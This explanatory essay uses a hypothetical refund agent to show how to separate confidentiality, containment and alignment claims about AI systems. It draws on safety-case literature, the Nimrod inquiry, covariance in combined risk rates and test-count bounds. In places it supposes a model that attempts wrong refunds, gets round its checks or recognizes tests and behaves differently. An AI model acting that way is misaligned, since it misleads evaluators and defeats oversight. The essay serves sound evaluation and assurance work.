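A result is evidence for a claim if it would probably have been different had the claim been false. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) quantifies this for red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behavior. Suppose a procedure provokes such behavior 90% of the time in a high-risk model and 10% of the time in an acceptable one. A single clean result then improves the odds that the model is acceptable by a factor of nine. If the procedure instead provokes harmful behavior in the acceptable model 85% of the time, even five clean results in a row improve the odds by a factor of less than nine.

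By this standard, the accountant's check of 25 former employees' logins is no evidence about alignment, because the result would be the same whether the agent paid the right people or the wrong ones. The same reasoning gives the following rules for the refund agent:

| Claim | Evidence that counts | Evidence that does not count by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Tests of who can read the emails; records showing that access rules worked throughout the period; checks of the agent's replies for other customers' data | Tests of the payment limits; a low rate of wrong refunds |
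| Containment | Attempts to break each limit from the agent's own account; inspection of the software that enforces the limits; attempts to get an employee to approve a false request | A quiet payment log; the model's refusals; proof that strangers can't log in |
| Alignment | What the model tried to do, including attempts that the software blocked; its error rate on ordinary and hostile emails; how its behavior changes when it suspects a test | A clean payment log; a filter that removes bad output; the model's own account of what it would do |

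The model's refusals don't count as evidence of containment because the containment claim is about what happens when the model doesn't refuse. As with the attempts to get a $51 refund, an evaluator can use one test for both claims by recording what the agent attempted separately from what happened.

Management system certificates are not in the middle column because they are only weak, indirect evidence. A company can mention them but should not list them as evidence that a payment limit holds.

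### The word "safe", rewritten as three claims

Suppose the refund company has a clean Type 2 SOC 2 report on security and confidentiality for January to June. The accountant tested staff access to customers' emails, carved out the model's developer and the cloud host, and did not test the agent's own account. The company has also paid for some tests of the agent. Its three claims could look like this, with invented figures:

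| Field | Confidentiality | Containment | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object and version | Email storage and refund agent 3.2 | Payment software 1.8 and the agent's account | The model in refund agent 3.2, with its instructions |
| Property claimed | Customers' emails reach only the customer, the shop and five support workers | No refund above $50 per order or to a card other than the one used for the purchase | The model attempts a wrong refund on fewer than 1 in 1,000 emails |
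| Source of harm | Outsiders, former staff and the agent's replies | The agent, whatever it tries | The model's choices, including when an email deceives it |
| Environment and permissions | The company's servers; the agent reads one shop's mail | The agent has one way to pay; staff check the order before paying more | Emails in English to clothing shops, with nothing to block a wrong refund |
| Evidence | The SOC 2 report; 500 replies checked by the company | 200 outside attempts to break each limit; code inspection | 3,000 test emails and no wrong attempts |
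| Level of assurance | Reasonable for staff access; low for replies | Moderate | Low, because the model may have recognized the tests |
| Events that end the claim | A new host, a leak, or 12 months | New payment software, new permissions, or one payment outside the limits | A new model or instructions, or three months |
| Exclusions | The model developer's and cloud host's own systems | Wrong refunds of $50 or less | Other languages; harms other than wrong refunds |
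| **Does the SOC 2 report support it?** | **In part: staff access, but not the agent's replies** | **No** | **No** |

The accountant could support more of the containment claim if the company described the payment limits as controls and had them tested from the agent's account. That would not support the alignment claim. The report covers only January to June, so even for confidentiality, a reader in October has to assume that the company hasn't changed anything important since.

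Few visitors would read a table this size on a website. The company could publish it on a linked page and write this on the front page:

> An independent accountant found that our controls over staff access to customers' emails worked from January to June. Our payment software limits refunds to $50 and to the original card, and outside testers could not break either limit. Our model attempted no wrong refunds in 3,000 test emails, but it may have recognized that they were tests.

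The SOC 2 badge belongs beside the first sentence only.

### Safety cases

A company can fill in all eight fields and still leave out why the evidence supports the claim. Engineers supply that reasoning in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes a British defense standard that defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and aviation, carmaking and healthcare have used them since. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) quotes a similar definition from the standard ISO/IEC 15026, which also calls for explicit assumptions.

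One common way of setting out a safety case is called claims, arguments and evidence. For the refund agent's payment limit, it might go like this:

- **Claim:** the agent cannot refund more than $50 per order.
- **Argument:** every payment passes through software that rejects larger amounts, the agent has no other way to pay, and skilled testers would probably have found a way around the limit if there were an easy one.
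- **Evidence:** the code, the agent's list of permissions, and 200 failed attempts.

Writing out the argument exposes its weak points. For example, a reader can ask whether the testers were skilled, or whether the agent could split one refund into two orders. Goal structuring notation (GSN) presents the same reasoning as a diagram. The author puts the claim at the top as a goal, then breaks it into smaller goals until evidence directly supports each one.

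Richard and colleagues think that, for AI agents, the weak part is the argument connecting test results to claims. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them, such as that behavior is repeatable and that tests of a component still predict its behavior once it is connected to others. Agents weaken all eight. The test results can be accurate and the claim clearly worded, but the results no longer support the claim. Miscategorization often has the same form. The shop owner who trusts a SOC 2 badge has real evidence and a sensible question but no argument connecting them.

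Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, applied the method to advanced AI systems that might cause a catastrophe. They distinguish four kinds of argument, and illustrate them by asking why a robber won't steal a diamond:

| Argument | Why the robber won't steal the diamond | Why the AI system won't cause a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The robber is an infant | It is not capable of it in any realistic setting |
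| "Control" | The robber is in jail | It is not capable of it given the restrictions around it |
| Trustworthiness | The robber does not steal | It behaves as intended even though it could do harm |
| Deference | The head of the security service says the diamond is secure | A credible AI adviser says the system is safe |

Trustworthiness is close to an alignment claim. Clymer and colleagues use "control" for something close to a containment claim, which is not what an auditor means by the word. Inability is of little use to the refund company, since any agent that can pay refunds can pay wrong ones. An argument from restrictions also relies on confidentiality, which isn't one of the four categories. It assumes that nobody has stolen the model's weights, because a thief could run the model without the restrictions.

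Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely on inability arguments while models were weak and move down the table as models became more capable. They thought the main trustworthiness arguments would probably need fundamental advances in research. The problems they identified include rare inputs that might cause terrible behavior without ever turning up in a test, and deployment conditions that may differ from those in the evaluation.

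According to Feakins and colleagues, Anthropic and Google DeepMind included safety cases in their safety policies, and the UK's AI Security Institute made them a research program in 2024. The institute's researchers have since published templates, including one for arguing that a model can't carry out serious cyberattacks. Feakins and colleagues object that this template bases a claim of no risk directly on evidence, with no argument in between. They also note that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate fields, which is a reason to be wary of a single case that covers both.

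Their main criticism is that AI safety cases mostly argue that a system is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and testing confirms only part of that safety. The criticism fits containment well, because the refund company can design a payment limit and explain why it works. It is harder to apply to alignment because, as Richard and colleagues point out, developers can't interpret the internal mechanisms of their most advanced models and have to rely mainly on watching what the models do.

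### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case can also be worthless. On September 2, 2006, a British reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel reached a hot pipe. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Its original manufacturers had prepared a safety case for the Ministry of Defence, which concluded that the aircraft was safe.

The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry into the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so preparing the safety case became "essentially a paperwork and 'tick-box' exercise" (quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*).

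According to Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, the Nimrod safety case did not properly deal with 40% of the risks, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. The crews and engineers who worked with the Nimrod had no part in writing the safety case, and very few knew it existed. More generally, auditors of military safety cases tended to check the process rather than the substance. Haddon-Cave had also seen GSN diagrams that were yards long, and warned that "there is a false comfort in complexity".

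A manager at the refund company who already believes that the agent is safe could fill in the claim form the same way, completing all eight fields in an afternoon and listing only harmless exclusions. To prevent this, the company could ask someone who wants to refute the claim to write the exclusions, and ask the support workers which complaints confuse the agent.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases and called them "invaluable" when people use them properly. The Review concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) treats this as evidence that safety cases are crucial if people use them well. The evidence is only moderate, because any careful search for fire hazards might have found the problem, whatever document it produced. *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* asks researchers to gather evidence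 on whether safety cases meet their intended needs.

Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases", to focus people on managing risk instead of assuming safety. In *Nimrod Review* (2009), a short public statement, Haddon-Cave welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of the 84 recommendations. Clymer and colleagues later suggested that outside experts write a risk case against an AI system, which regulators would read alongside the developer's safety case, as in a trial. Feakins and colleagues reply that the ministry reviewed and rejected risk cases, and that they were meant to replace safety cases rather than accompany them. This is a fair point about the history, but it doesn't show that having outside experts argue against a system is a bad idea.

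British regulators kept the method and now teach how it can fail. *MASSC Issue 3*, the manual from the military aviation regulator (MAA), explains how to structure claims, arguments and evidence, and its chapter on pitfalls uses the Nimrod as an example. The nuclear regulator (ONR) covers the same shortcomings in an appendix to its guide for inspectors.

### Why the rates cannot simply be multiplied

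A company with a figure for alignment and another for containment may want to combine them. Suppose the refund company's agent handles 10,000 tasks a month for all its shops. The model attempts something harmful, such as an undeserved refund, in 1 of every 1,000 tasks. Automatic checks block 99% of harmful attempts. The expected number of harmful events per month seems to be

10,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.1,

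or about one every ten months.

Now suppose the attempts cluster in situations where the checks block only 80% of them. The expected number is then

10,000 × 0.001 × 0.20 = 2

a month, which is 20 times as many. The chance of at least one harmful event in a given month rises from about 10% to about 86%, if the events are otherwise independent.

Both of the company's original figures could still be correct as averages:

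| Kind of task | Share of tasks | Harmful attempts per 1,000 tasks | Share of attempts the checks would block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 95% | 0 | 100% |
| Long dispute | 5% | 20 | 80% |
| Average over all tasks | | 1 | 99% |

In a month with 10,000 tasks, the agent handles 500 long disputes and makes 10 harmful attempts, all in those disputes. The checks block eight of the attempts. The 99% figure is misleading because it comes mostly from ordinary requests, in which the agent never attempts anything harmful.

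In general, let *a* be the rate of harmful attempts in a given kind of task, and *u* the share of attempts that the checks let through. The average of their product is

average(*a* × *u*) = average(*a*) × average(*u*) + covariance(*a*, *u*).

The covariance measures how much the two rise and fall together. Here the equation is 0.0002 = 0.00001 + 0.00019, so multiplying the averages misses 95% of the risk. Multiplying them is accurate only if the covariance is zero, and there is good reason to expect it won't be. A confusing email might mislead both the agent and a second AI model that checks its work, especially if both come from the same developer. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns similarly that backup components in robots may depend on the same software or power supply.

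Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an extreme example, in which one hidden fact decides whether an agent succeeds at every step of a task. Suppose the agent succeeds only if someone left a password unchanged, which happens in 1% of cases. The agent then succeeds at each of two steps 1% of the time. Multiplying the rates suggests that it completes both steps in 1 of 10,000 cases, but it actually completes both in 1 of 100.

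The company can avoid most of this problem by measuring what percentage of attempts the checks block in each kind of task and using the lowest figure. If there are 10 attempts a month and the lowest figure is 80%, it should expect no more than two harmful events a month, however the attempts are spread across the kinds of task. This works only if the company has thought of all the relevant kinds of task and has the attempt rate right.

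### What 300 clean tests show

Suppose an evaluator gives the agent 300 independent tests and it passes them all. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. To find the highest failure rate that the result leaves plausible, the evaluator sets this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

If 299 tests produce no failures, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. Kaur gives 299 as the minimum number of tests for a 1% rate and traces the method to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives a quick approximation of the upper limit on the failure rate.

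A system with a perfect score on 300 tests could still fail 1% of the time, which would mean 100 wrong refunds a month for a company with 10,000 monthly tasks. A perfect score is of very little use for estimating rare harms. Kaur calculates that a clean result on 520 prompts barely helps to distinguish a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 2,000.

The bound also applies only to conditions like those in the test. If the 300 emails matched the company's normal mix, only about 15 of them would be long disputes, which is where all the harmful attempts happen in the example above. If the agent passed all 15, that would rule out only failure rates above about 18% in such disputes. The bound also assumes that the tests are independent. If the evaluator wrote 10 emails and reworded each 30 times, the agent might treat every version of an email alike. The 300 tests would then provide about as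 much evidence as 10, enough to rule out only failure rates above about 26%.

The company must also list every set of tests in the evidence field, including those it abandoned after a failure. Suppose an agent has a true failure rate of 1%, and after each failure the company makes a change that doesn't help and starts a new set of 300 tests. Each set has about a 5% chance of having no failures, so within 10 sets the company has about a 40% chance of getting a perfect score to publish.

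A tester may worry more about kinds of failure that haven't appeared yet. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) builds on an idea from the 1950s for estimating the chance of meeting a new species. If 300 tests reveal three kinds of failure exactly once each, the chance that the next test reveals a new kind is roughly 3 in 300, or 1%. The paper's method gives an upper limit on this chance that remains valid even if the tester checks it after every test and stops as soon as the limit is low enough. The basic version requires tests drawn from the same mix of tasks as in deployment. An extension allows a different mix if the tester knows how the two differ.

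### Objections to separating the claims

Buyers want a single badge, and a shop owner with 20 minutes to choose a supplier has good reason to want one. A single badge can work if the issuer publishes the rule for awarding it. For example, an issuer could award a badge for "refunds up to $50" only if all three claims concern the same version of the same agent and each reaches a stated level of assurance. The badge would show the lowest of the three levels, so strong evidence about email storage couldn't make up for weak evidence about refunds. Buyers would get a simple answer to one specific question, and insurers or regulators who need the details could still look them up.

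A badge like this would be harder to sell. Many agents would fail to earn it, and most that earned it would show a low level because of the alignment claim. Companies might prefer a competing badge with weaker requirements, much as dubious websites wanted the TRUSTe seal. Large customers could help by refusing badges that are not supported by the three claims.

The claims overlap, so one fault can refute two of them, as when the agent keeps sending customers each other's addresses. The company should still keep the claims separate and record the fault under both, since it may need both a filter on outgoing messages and a better model.

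Overlap creates a risk of counting evidence twice, as a buyer might when an AI audit relies on an earlier SOC 2 report. Numbering each test and using that number wherever the test appears would make the duplication obvious.

**Safety depends on the measures together.** The arithmetic supports this objection, because two correct averages gave an answer 20 times too low. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker combined two AI models. Each model produced unsafe output less than 3% of the time when attacked alone, but the combination did so 43% of the time. Three sound claims about an agent are therefore not enough to support a claim about the whole service.

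The company also needs a claim about the whole service, with its own evidence. The most direct evidence would come from running the complete service and counting harmful events, but showing with 95% confidence that there are no more than 0.1 harmful events per 10,000 tasks would take about 300,000 tasks without a harmful event, which is two and a half years of the company's work. Separate claims make the problem manageable because the evaluator can find the kinds of task in which the model makes harmful attempts, then test the checks heavily on those. A combined rating would hide the information needed to do this.

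No one can currently certify that a model will behave as intended in every situation, and even good test results are hard to interpret when models recognize tests. This is a reason to keep alignment separate, because in a combined claim the evidence for email security would make up for the missing evidence about the model. An evaluator can still support a narrow claim, such as an error rate on a stated kind of email, at a low level of assurance. Richard and colleagues similarly conclude that existing evidence doesn't support broad claims about the behavior of military agents, but that narrower claims are possible if the testing methods mature.

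A company with no good evidence should write "no claim" in the alignment column. Companies that do this may lose customers to competitors that leave the column out, so a buyer should ask every supplier to fill it in. How much "no claim" matters depends on what the agent can do within its limits. A shop owner might reasonably accept it for an agent that can refund $50 at a time, with a daily cap and an employee who reviews a sample of refunds, but a bank should not accept it for an agent that can transfer $5 million without approval.
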